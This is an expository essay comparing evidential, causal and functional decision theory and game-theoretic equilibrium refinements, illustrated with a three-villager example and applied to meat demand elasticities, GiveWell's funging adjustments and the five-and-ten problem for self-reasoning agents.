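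The model's "everyone" is narrower than the proverb's because it includes only those who want to do the thing. In Bridge, no one in the village wants to work on the bridge, so it would still have no crew if everyone who wanted to go felt free to go. Ann's stakes would then be 0, as they are when the others' choices are held fixed. The same restriction explains why a man may use his new hook with a clear conscience on a lake where nobody else wants to fish.

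## 1969 to 1981: Acts as causes and acts as evidence

Someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" may be making a forecast. If her neighbours think much as she does, her decision to stay at home is evidence that they will too, even if none of them can see her. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should count this evidence when she compares her options. The argument began in 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle from the physicist William Newcomb.

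### Newcomb's problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a version in which an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

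| | Million in the box | No million in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more. Yet people who take only one box nearly always get the million, while people who take both almost never do. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly over what it is. Professional philosophers were still split in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, with 39.0 percent favouring taking both boxes and 31.2 percent favouring taking one.

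### Two expected levels

The two answers correspond to two readings of "E[V given a]". The evidential expectation, which Richard Jeffrey made the centre of his decision theory in 1965, uses ordinary conditional probability. For each outcome o,

evidential expectation of V = sum over o of P(o given a) × V(o)

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then has an evidential expectation of 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 990,000 dollars. Taking both has an expectation of 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 11,000 dollars. On this calculation, taking one box is better, and the stakes are the difference, 979,000 dollars.

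Robert Stalnaker suggested an alternative in a letter of 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, worked it out and made it public. They replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a counterfactual:

causal expectation of V = sum over o of P(if a were done, o would happen) × V(o)

The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the probability p that it would hold the million is the same for either act. Taking one box has a causal expectation of p × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both has 1,000 dollars more. The stakes are therefore 1,000 dollars whatever p is, and taking both boxes is better. On the evidential reading, the stakes of the same choice are nearly a thousand times larger, and taking one box is better.

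David Lewis gave a more general causal formula in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988). He averaged over what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts:

causal expectation of V = sum over K of P(K) × V(a and K)

In Newcomb's problem there are two such hypotheses, that the million is there whatever the agent does and that it is missing whatever she does. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, shows that the two causal formulas agree as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. They can disagree when there is no such fact. Suppose someone offers you, for 100 dollars, a bet that pays 1 dollar on heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if you accepted. Then "you would lose 99 dollars"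 and "you would lose 100 dollars" are both untrue, so each gets probability zero, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero. Lewis avoided this by letting a hypothesis specify the chances of the outcomes.

A third way of writing the difference is the most useful when other people are involved. Let a be the act and s any state of the world that the act cannot affect. In Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the two formulas differ only in how they weight each state: the evidential formula uses P(s given a), and the causal one uses P(s). When people choose without seeing one another, s includes what the others do. Someone who is unsure what the others are doing therefore gets the causal expectation by applying the rule that holds others fixed to each possibility and averaging the results.

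### From the predictor to a fellow prisoner

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that ordinary people who resemble each other can face Newcomb's problem, even without an extraordinary predictor.

His two prisoners are in separate rooms. Each may take 1,000 dollars or leave it, and each gets a million if the other leaves his thousand. The payoffs for each prisoner are those in the table above, with "the other leaves his thousand" in place of "million in the box". This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by taking the selfish option whatever the other does, but both do better if neither takes it than if both do.

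Lewis got from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma by removing details that don't matter. The prediction need not come first, as long as the agent's choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, if the million depends on the result of some process that could be used to make one. The best such process would be to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same situation and see what it does. But a replica need not be perfect, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

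With these prizes, a replica that matches the agent's choice only slightly more than half the time is enough for evidential expectation to favour leaving the thousand while causal expectation favours taking it. Let p be the probability that the two choose alike if the agent takes the thousand, and q the probability that they choose alike if he leaves it. The evidential expectation of leaving it is q × 1,000,000, and that of taking it is 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000. Leaving it has the higher evidential expectation when p + q is more than 1.001, so the average of p and q must be above 0.5005. In general, the average must be above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger.

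Lewis thought that a prisoner should take the thousand however alike the two prisoners were, since the other prisoner's choice does not depend on his. Others, including Leslie (1991), drew the opposite lesson from the same argument. Leslie imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which a man who throws a stone can be certain that his double throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the second throw, and held that it is as good as real causation for getting things done.

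Lewis's argument turns Newcomb's problem into a rule for reasoning about other agents, which treats one agent's act as evidence of how the others act.

### The village with like-minded neighbours

To apply this rule to the village, we set aside the earlier motives and suppose that the three villagers grew up together and tend to make the same decisions. They choose at the same moment and cannot see each other. Whatever Ann does, Ben and Cal each have an independent 0.7 chance of doing the same, and otherwise stay at home. Ann knows her own habits, so before deciding she gives herself a 0.1 chance of going to the bridge, 0.8 of going to the river and 0.1 of staying at home.

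In the evidential calculation, if Ann goes to the bridge, both neighbours join her with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so Bridge has an expected level of 90 × 0.49 = 44.1. If she goes anywhere else, Bridge is at 0. Watch is at 30 if she goes to the river and at 0 if she doesn't, because each neighbour either copies her or stays at home, so neither will be at the river without her. Promise is at 10 if she stays at home and at 0 otherwise.

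To calculate the causal numbers, Ann must first forecast her neighbours without assuming anything about her own act. Both are at the bridge with probability 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049. Given that she goes to the river, at least one of them is there with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so the overall probability of at least one neighbour at the river is 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728. These two overall probabilities stay the same whatever she does. If she goes to the bridge, Bridge has an expected level of 90 × 0.049 = 4.41. Watch is at 30 if she goes to the river and has an expected level of 30 × 0.728 = 21.84 if she doesn't, a difference of 8.16.

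| Expectation | Value | Ann at the bridge | Ann at the river | Ann at home | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Bridge | 44.1 | 0 | 0 | 44.1 |
| Evidential | Watch | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Evidential | Promise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Causal | Bridge | 4.41 | 0 | 0 | 4.41 |
| Causal | Watch | 21.84 | 30 | 21.84 | 8.16 |
| Causal | Promise | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Evidentially, Ann's choice matters most to Bridge and least to Promise. Causally, the ranking is completely reversed. Each person's behaviour and Ann's initial probabilities are the same in both halves of the table.

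The evidential ranking depends on how alike the villagers are. If c is the probability that each neighbour copies Ann, the stakes for Bridge are 90 × c², while Watch stays at 30. Bridge overtakes Watch when c² exceeds 1/3, or c exceeds about 0.58. If c is 0, the neighbours always stay at home, and the scores are 0, 30 and 10, as they were with the others fixed. If c is 1, the scores are 90, 30 and 10, the same as for "What if everyone did that?" So the evidential rule gives that question weight only to the extent that other people really would do the same, which seems sensible.

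### Ann's forecast of herself

The causal stakes depend on what Ann expects herself to do, because her neighbours resemble her and a forecast of her act is also a forecast of theirs. The causal stakes for Bridge are 44.1 times her credence that she will go to the bridge. For Watch they are 30 × (1 − 0.91 × her credence that she will go to the river). If she is nearly certain she will watch the river, the stakes for Watch fall to about 2.7, since one of the others will almost certainly be there too. If she is nearly certain she will go to the bridge, the causal stakes for all three values are nearly the same as the evidential ones.

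This can leave her unable to settle on an act. Suppose again that she wants the sum of the three values to be as high as possible. On the evidential calculation, she should go to the bridge, for 44.1. On the causal one, the bridge gives her 4.41 + 21.84 = 26.25, the river 30, and home 21.84 + 10 = 31.84, so she should stay at home and let the others watch. But once she is sure that she will stay at home, she should expect Ben and Cal to do so too. Nobody will be at the river, so she would do better to go there, for 30 instead of 10. Once she is sure that she will go to the river, the others are probably going as well, and staying at home looks better again, at 37.3 to 30. The bridge is the only choice she would have no reason to change once she was sure of it.

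The best act in the village depends on where the others are, whereas in Newcomb's problem taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more in every state, so the probabilities don't affect the advice.

Isaac Levi, a philosopher of probability, rejected the whole idea of such self-forecasts. He held that while people are deliberating they have no credences about what they will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce answered that a deliberating agent may have such credences, and that causal decision theory can do without them. That is true of the formula, which needs only the probability that Ben and Cal are at the bridge. But Ann has to get this probability from somewhere, and here her best evidence about them is her knowledge of herself. (The evidential formula does need a credence for every act, and none of them can be zero, as the choice between the five-dollar and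 ten-dollar bills showed.)

### Dominance against success

The main argument for the causal side is dominance. If one act is better than another in every possible state, and the agent has no influence over which state obtains, she should choose the better act. The argument is more vivid if bystanders can see into the opaque box from behind, a variation published in Scientific American (1974). Whether they see a million dollars or an empty box, they know that the agent would be 1,000 dollars better off taking both boxes. Lewis accused evidential theorists of "managing the news", which means choosing an act to receive good news about something they cannot change.

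Many readers of Scientific American objected that dominance arguments work only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and in Newcomb's problem they aren't. Dominance does need some restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. He is wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. A causal theorist can say that dominance fails here because the act influences the state, and an evidential theorist can say that it fails because the act and the state are correlated. Both restrictions rule out the student's argument. They differ only when the act is correlated with the state but doesn't influence it, as in Newcomb's problem.

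The main argument for the evidential side is that people who take one box end up rich, while people who take both foresee that they won't. Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get the rewards. The people who took both boxes could not have got the million by choosing differently, because it was never in the box.

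In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis concluded that evidential theorists did not have to accept this reply. He imagined a predictor who rewards whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. Once the predictor has convincingly announced this, people can expect the rewarded choice to make them rich, so it becomes rational by evidential standards. The same choice would then be both rational and irrational by those standards, which is impossible. No predictor can therefore do to evidential choosers who know how the rewards work what Newcomb's predictor does to causal choosers. Lewis still favored taking both boxes, but he called the dispute a standoff.

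Causal theorists have looked for a better account of what success shows about rationality. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* ties rationality to the wealth people create in the long run rather than the wealth they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reply: before the prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a habit of taking one box, although taking one box is still irrational when the time comes. Close to a million dollars is then at stake in the choice of habit, compared with $1,000 in the act itself.

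The two sides are comparing different things. The 979,000 dollars is the average difference in winnings between people who take one box and people who take both, and the box's contents mostly differed between the two groups. The 1,000 dollars is the difference between the two acts for one person, with the box's contents held fixed. Even a committed causal theorist can use evidential stakes to predict how well villages with different Anns will do, but the two sides still disagree about whether Ann should use them to choose.

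### Kittens, cigarettes and a tickle

The evidential answer makes people rich in Newcomb's problem, but it looks foolish in other cases with the same structure. The best known of these is the smoking lesion, which *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) calls Fisher's smoking gene problem. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence that a person has the condition, but it does not harm their health.

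Everitt and colleagues prefer a version that nobody can confuse with the medical facts. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant side effects, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Suppose that petting it is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −100, and that 20 percent of those who pet the kitten have the parasite, against 5 percent of those who don't. The evidential expectation is 1 − 20 = −19 for petting and −5 for not petting, so on this measure the agent shouldn't pet the kitten. But she either already has the parasite or doesn't, and she can't catch it from the kitten, so petting is causally better by 1.

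Ellery Eells, who defended the evidential theory, replied in the early 1980s that the theory doesn't give this advice. The parasite affects the agent's choice through her desires. If she can feel how much she wants to pet the kitten, she already has that evidence of the parasite, and petting the kitten gives her no more. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt urge. Given the urge, the probability of the parasite is the same for both acts, so the evidential and causal expectations agree.

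Eells thought that the same reasoning would lead an evidential chooser to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The defence assumes that people know their own desires and that their choices come from those desires. Lewis objected that a theory of choice should also cover people who lack this self-knowledge. Paul Horwich added that someone could know her desires and still not know how they produce her decisions. A predictor may also know more than the agent does about how she decides.

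In the village, whether the defence works depends on why the neighbours are alike. If they share a fondness for building things, Ann can notice her own fondness before she decides. She then learns nothing more about Ben and Cal from her choice, and the two sets of stakes are the same. But if they share a way of thinking a problem through, she can't find out where the reasoning leads until she finishes it, and by then she has chosen. The smoking lesion is therefore a weaker objection to evidential reasoning about similar choosers than to evidential reasoning about parasites.

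### Supposing a different answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later built functional decision theory on this kind of likeness. An agent who uses the theory asks what would happen if her decision procedure recommended one act or another. A different recommendation would also change what others who follow the same procedure do, and what a predictor who has studied it predicts. The theory belongs to a family of logical decision theories, and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* applies the same approach to elections, where a single ballot may not matter but many voters think alike.

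In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) illustrates the theory with a woman and her clone who are under arrest. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Under causal decision theory, each should confess. But both would follow whatever their shared decision procedure recommended, so functional decision theory favours silence. Evidential decision theory also favours silence here, but for a different reason, since functional decision theory would not count a correlation that came only from a shared parasite.

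Schwarz, who refereed a paper on the theory for a philosophy journal, objected that its central supposition has no definite content. What a procedure recommends in a given problem is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it recommended something else means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to work out the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition, which they acknowledge is an open question. As with the agent that took the five-dollar bill, the falsehood would imply anything, including that the second box holds a round square. It is also unclear whether a procedure that gave a different answer to one problem would still give the same answers to others.

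The gap matters even more for people who are only roughly alike. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of herself, and that this control drops sharply as the likeness weakens, but they leave open how it would work. Ben and Cal copy Ann 70 percent of the time, and the theory so far doesn't determine how much of this copying comes from shared reasoning. The stakes for Bridge are presumably close to the evidential 44.1 if all of it does, and close to the causal 4.41 if none does.

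Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. If the woman cared as much about her clone's sentence as her own, staying silent would never turn out worse than confessing, and ordinary causal reasoning would be enough. This is a good answer for selfish prisoners, but it doesn't help in the bridge case, because Ann already cares about the total for the whole village and would still stay at home if she reasoned causally.

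## 1950 to 2018: Equilibrium responses and trembling hands

If Ben can see where Ann goes, his choice can depend on hers even if the two of them think nothing alike. He looks, and then he does what suits him. Economists usually predict such reactions by working out an equilibrium, and this supplies a rule for the others: whatever the agent does, everyone else replies as their equilibrium policies direct. If b*(a) stands for their replies to the act a, then

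stakes with others responding = max over a of V(a, b*(a)) − min over a of V(a, b*(a))

John Nash defined this kind of equilibrium in 1950. *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory* (Myerson, 1999) starts its account of the intellectual revolution that followed with 16 November 1949, the day a journal received Nash's first paper on it. Nash required only that no player could gain by changing just their own policy, and a foolish reply to something that never happens doesn't leave a player worse off. His condition therefore doesn't limit what people would do in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. The stakes formula depends on those situations, because the agent does only one of the acts it compares.

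### One day, nine equilibria

Ann still prefers the river whatever Ben does, and Cal still never works, so only Ben's policy is left to work out. He moves second and needs a plan for each of the three places where he might see Ann. If she is at the river, he stays at home. Under Nash's condition, he can plan any of his three options in each of the other two cases, so there are nine equilibria (not counting those in which Ben picks at random), all with the same outcome.

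In one of the nine, Ben stays at home whatever Ann does. If she left the river, nobody would watch it, so her choice has stakes of 30 for Watch. In another, Ben watches whenever Ann doesn't, and the stakes are 0. The stakes are also 30 in the other seven, because in each of them Ben leaves the river unwatched after at least one of Ann's acts. If Ann never missed a day, someone could observe the village for years without learning which policy Ben has.

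In the village, the gap affects only the measure, but in other cases it can also affect what people do. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe a game in which the first player can stop at once, for 2 to herself and 5 to the second player, or let him choose. He can then pick either 4 for her and 1 for himself, or 0 for both. In one Nash equilibrium, she stops because he would pick 0 for both. But he prefers 1 to 0, so he would never pick that, and if she realised this she would let him choose and get 4. Her stakes are 2 whichever option she expects him to pick, but stopping is better only if he would pick 0 for both.

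### Slips of the hand

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, closed part of the gap in 1965. He required the players' policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from any point that the players would recognise if they got there. Once Ann has gone home, the rest of the game is Ben's choice between 25 for watching and 0 for staying in, so his policy must be to watch. The same is true if she is at the bridge. Only one of the nine equilibria passes this test, and the stakes for Watch are 0.

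The test fails if Ben sees a little less. Suppose fog hides the bridge and Ann's house, so that he can tell whether she is at the river but not where else she might be. If the river is empty, she could be at either of the other two places. A subgame has to begin at a single known position, so none begins there, and the policy of always staying at home passes again, even though watching would bring Ben 25 wherever Ann had gone. Selten returned to the problem in 1975 in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, where he renamed his first test "subgame perfect" and admitted that "the earlier use of the word 'perfect' was premature".

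His new idea was that players sometimes slip. Each of them has a small probability, a tremble, of doing any act they don't intend, so play reaches every situation now and then and a foolish reply costs something. Suppose Ann misses the river with probability e. Ben's two policies then compare as follows:

- Always staying at home brings him 30 × (1 − e).
- Watching whenever the river is empty brings him 30 × (1 − e) + 25e.

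The second is better by 25e, however small e is. An equilibrium is perfect in Selten's new sense if each player's policy remains a best reply along some series of trembles that shrink to zero. Only the second policy meets this condition, in fog or in clear weather. Ben may slip too. If he fails to turn up with probability d when he means to watch, the stakes for Watch are 30d, which shrink to zero as d does.

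Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided the players never forget what they knew or did. Every perfect equilibrium is also subgame perfect.

### Which slips are likelier

Ben's decision in the fog was easy because watching was best wherever Ann had gone. Suppose he now has another motive and would gain 60 from a day's work at the bridge with Ann, though he still loses 5 by working. If he finds the river empty, watching it brings him 25 for certain. Going to the bridge brings him 55 if Ann is there and −5 if she is at home. Let r be the probability that she is at the bridge, given that she isn't at the river. Going to the bridge is then worth 60r − 5 to him, which is more than 25 when r is above one half.

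| Where Ann's slips take her | r | Ben's best reply to an empty river | Stakes for Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home twice as often as the bridge | 1/3 | Watch the river | 0 |
| The bridge twice as often as home | 2/3 | Go to the bridge | 30 |

Selten's definition allows either pattern of slips, and the pattern doesn't change as the slips shrink. Both equilibria are perfect, so the stakes for Watch are 0 or 30 depending on which mistake Ann is more likely to make, even if she almost never makes either.

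Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed a restriction on the trembles. In a proper equilibrium, as he called it, if one mistake is worse for a player than another, the ratio of the worse one's probability to the other's must go to zero. Suppose Ann dislikes the walk to the bridge and would lose 1 by going there. Then r goes to zero, Ben watches the river, and the stakes are 0. If she would instead lose 1 by staying at home, r goes to one, Ben heads for the bridge, and the stakes are 30. If she doesn't mind either way, Myerson's condition doesn't determine r. The stakes seem to depend too heavily on a slight preference between two things that Ann never does.

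*Computational Game Theory* (Dán, 2025) credits Myerson with a game that makes clear he had a good reason to restrict the trembles. Both players receive the amount shown.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| Bottom | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Without Bottom and Right, Middle and Centre form a Nash equilibrium, but trembles eliminate it, because Top is never worse than Middle and is better if the other player slips to Left. Adding Bottom and Right changes this, even though nobody has any reason to choose them. Compared with Middle, Top now gains 1 if the other player slips to Left and loses 2 if he slips to Right. So if slips to Right are more than half as likely as slips to Left, Middle is the better choice, and the bad equilibrium becomes perfect. Myerson's condition eliminates it again, because slipping from Centre to Right lowers the player's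 payoff by 7, while slipping to Left doesn't lower it at all. The full game has three Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises, of which two are perfect and one is proper.

In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) used beliefs to handle situations that play never reaches. For every situation a player might face, a sequential equilibrium specifies the player's belief about how the game has gone so far, and each policy is the best one given those beliefs. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that some series of shrinking trembles would produce them by the ordinary rules of probability.

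*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* uses a job market example to show why such beliefs matter. A company uses an algorithm to decide whom to hire. The algorithm can observe whether an applicant went to university, but not whether they are naturally hard-working. Lazy people find university harder. Suppose that in equilibrium nobody goes. The company then has no experience of what a degree indicates, and how much the choice to get one matters to a worker depends on what the algorithm would infer from it.

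For Ben in the fog, consistency rules nothing out, because for any value of r, some series of trembles would produce it. Consistency would matter if Cal also saw the empty river, because he and Ben would then have to agree about where Ann probably was. Hillas and Kohlberg report that sequential and perfect equilibria coincide except for a negligible set of payoffs, so the two definitions usually leave the same questions open. Kreps and Wilson had tried to derive consistency from a more basic principle, but Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found an error in the derivation. Hillas and Kohlberg call the error fatal, although they think later work made consistency look more natural.

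### Accident, news or plan

With trembles, every unexpected act is an accident, but Ben might explain Ann's absence from the river differently. Perhaps she has learned that the water is low, so nobody needs to watch it today. Suppose he gives this explanation probability s. Watching then gains him 30 × (1 − s) − 5 over staying at home, so he stays at home if s is above 5/6. In that case Watch, as we defined it, has stakes of 30 again.

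Hillas and Kohlberg discuss roughly this criticism of Selten's method. To work out what people would do after an irrational act, the method assumes that everyone still considers everyone else rational, although they have just seen evidence to the contrary. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine showed in 1988 that every Nash equilibrium is defensible again if players may take a surprising act as a sign that the game, including other people's payoffs, is not what they thought. That would bring back all nine of Ben's policies.

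An unexpected act can also look like part of a plan. In a game due to Kohlberg and Mertens, the first player can take a sure 2 or go on to a second stage, where both players choose simultaneously. Coordinating one way gives her 4 and him 1, coordinating the other way gives her 1 and him 4, and failing to coordinate gives them both nothing. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, she takes the 2 because she expects to get only 1 in the second stage. But if she did go on, he should infer that she is aiming for the 4, since it is the only second-stage payoff better than a sure 2, and play along. If he thought her hand had slipped, he would have no reason to play along.

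When Ann compares her options, she considers what would happen if she chose each one deliberately. Ben's reply to an accident belongs in the formula only if he would reply to a deliberate choice in the same way. In the original village he would, because an empty river is worth 25 to him however it became empty.

### More than one survivor

Even the strictest conditions on trembles often leave several equilibria. Suppose each villager would gain 30 from a mended bridge, would lose 5 by working, and cares about nothing else. Ann goes to the bridge. Ben and Cal can both see her but not each other. If each expects the other to come, both come and gain 25. If each expects the other to stay at home, both stay, because either would lose 5 by going and the bridge would still lack a worker. In both outcomes, Ben and Cal would each do worse by switching alone, so small trembles can't eliminate either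 outcome, whatever the relative proportions of the trembles. Ann's choice has stakes of 90 for Bridge in the first case and 0 in the second.

Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish refinement, which discards equilibria that rational players would reject, from selection, which picks one of those that remain. John Harsanyi and Selten attempted a general theory of selection in a 1988 book. In the bridge example, Ben should go if he thinks the chance that Cal will go is more than one in six, but the game doesn't determine what he thinks. Someone who has to put a number on the stakes could assign probabilities to the equilibria. If there is a 40 percent chance that Ben and Cal would both come, the stakes for Bridge are 36.

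For some values it hardly matters which equilibrium people reach. Suppose that Ben and Cal both have Ben's original motives, and Ann leaves the river. One of them will go and watch it, and which one goes matters for Ben's day off but not for Watch. There is also an equilibrium in which each of them goes with probability 5/6, so nobody watches the river one time in 36, and the stakes for Watch are about 0.8 instead of 0.

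### One shopper stops buying chicken

When one shopper gives up chicken, the price falls very slightly, and other people buy a little more. In large markets, economists can estimate this response from data on prices and quantities. Kagan's argument about the butcher left this response out by assuming that each chicken a customer didn't buy meant one fewer chicken ordered, on average.

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Let s be the elasticity of supply and d the size of the elasticity of demand. The price falls until other buyers' extra purchases and producers' cuts together make up for the missing customer, and the two contribute in the ratio d to s. For each pound that the shopper gives up, then,

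fall in production = s / (s + d)

If producers ignore the price, s is 0 and production doesn't fall, because other people eat everything the shopper leaves. If a small drop in price makes producers cut back heavily, the result is close to 1, as it would be with the other buyers' purchases held fixed.

The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated these responses for their book *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011). Tomasik's *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (2009) gives the figures from a draft.

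| If one person gives up | Total consumption falls by |
|---|---|
| One egg | 0.91 egg |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb |
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb |

Given these figures, the formula implies that the supply of chicken is about three times as responsive to price as demand is, and the supply of eggs about ten times as responsive.

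These figures probably understate the long-run effect. Cattle farmers respond slowly partly because it takes a year to get a calf and longer to raise it, but that delay matters much less over a decade than over a season. If an industry can grow or shrink without changing its cost per pound, the price eventually returns to where it was, and the long-run figure is 1. People have nevertheless kept using the estimates for years. In *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* (2019), a new vegetarian wrote to Tomasik for a better number and ended up with the same 0.76.

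The response of other buyers thus seems to reduce the stakes of giving up chicken by about a quarter at most, much less than Ben's response reduced Ann's. But these figures are averages, and they don't address Budolfson's point about a customer who has reason to think the next order is a long way off.

### If another donor would have paid

Charity evaluators routinely adjust for other people's reactions. GiveWell, an American organisation that directs money to health programmes in poor countries, calls it "funging" when its grant displaces money that others would have given, and "leverage" when the grant attracts money from others. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) works through the case of seasonal malaria medicine for children. GiveWell thought there was a 20 percent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if it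 did not, and a 65 percent chance in Togo. It rated the programme in Sokoto at about 30 times the value of giving people cash, and the one in Togo at about 11 times.

Displaced money still has some value, because the other funder spends it on something else. When the other funder was the Global Fund, an international body that finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, GiveWell estimated that this spending was about 14 percent as valuable as the malaria programme. On a rough calculation, a grant in Sokoto keeps 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14, or 83 percent, of its apparent value, and a grant in Togo keeps 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.14, or 44 percent. That difference would reduce Sokoto's 30 to about 16 in Togo, so other differences between the two places must explain the rest of the gap.

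A reader asked whether GiveWell's figures of 20 and 65 percent were arbitrary. A staff member replied that the estimates were "necessarily subjective guesses", and that GiveWell had occasionally checked whether programmes it declined to fund went ahead without it. This is the sensible test, since it shows what happens without the grant. For a 2023–24 malaria grant in Uganda and Mozambique, GiveWell deducted 19 percent for funging, with a wide plausible range of 11 to 42 percent.

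The correct deduction also changes with other funders' budgets. It shrinks as other donors withdraw, because more then depends on the donor who stays. When GiveWell considered a mosquito net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Global Fund was cutting campaigns and the American malaria programme had lost funding. GiveWell estimated only a 5 percent chance that anyone else would pay to run the campaign, and deducted 4 percent.

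The largest grant in GiveWell's history, made in 2026, is worth 276 million dollars and will pay for nets across the same country. GiveWell expects it to distribute about 92 million nets, but thinks that 46 million of them would have reached people anyway. The grant therefore costs 3 dollars for each net distributed and 6 dollars for each additional one. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* reports that GiveWell had earlier underestimated how many people would get nets without its campaigns, and that correcting this lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 percent.

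### Allowing for one's own slips

Selten's players allow for their own future slips as well as other people's. Hillas and Kohlberg describe a game by Jean-François Mertens in which this matters. Two people agree on the right decision and vote on which of them should make it. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically. If each votes for himself, a coin toss settles who decides. In every perfect equilibrium, at least one of them is sure to vote for the other, because one of the two must be at least as likely as the other to make the wrong decision by mistake, and he does better to leave the decision to his colleague.

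Eric van Damme proposed a variation in 1984 in which players allow for other people's slips but not for their own. Both voters then vote for themselves. The disagreement resembles the one about Professor Procrastinate, who had to decide whether to plan around his own failings. Here, too, the answer depends on whether the slips are real. A voter should let his colleague press the button if his own hand really shakes, but he has no reason to distrust himself if the slips are only a device for testing equilibria.

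### An agent that knows what it will do

An agent also needs some uncertainty about its present act to compare that act with the alternatives. As the five-and-ten problem showed, it can't condition on an act it is certain not to do, and if it relies on proofs instead, it may take the five-dollar bill rather than the ten.

Demski and Garrabrant describe this agent as a program with access to its own code and the code of its surroundings. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One sentence of this form, S, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

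1. Suppose that S has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the five is worth 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and a false premise implies anything.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by following the same steps.
4. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, S is true", it can prove S itself.
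5. So S does have a proof, and the agent takes the five.

Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, because the extra time lets it find the misleading proof. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, and has no default, will take the ten in this simple case. But if its surroundings are harder to predict, the misleading proof can be the shorter one.

A little uncertainty isn't enough either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left-hand path and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The probability of going right is now above zero, so the agent can calculate what to expect there. It expects disaster, because an agent with damaged circuits would have many other problems, so it goes left for a bad reason. Ann could make the same mistake. Suppose she has only ever stayed at home when she was ill, and Ben spent those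 days nursing her. The river has been empty whenever she stayed at home, so she concludes that 30 points depend on her. But if she had stayed at home when she was well, Ben would have gone to the river in her place.

### Exploring with small probability

The usual remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent occasionally choose its act at random. Ann could roll dice each morning and, on one day in a hundred, toss a coin to choose between the bridge and home. The dice don't depend on her health, so on those days she would find out what Ben does when she is away and well. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it might then treat the exploring days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the others. They suggest that an agent that becomes too sure which act it will take should take a different one.

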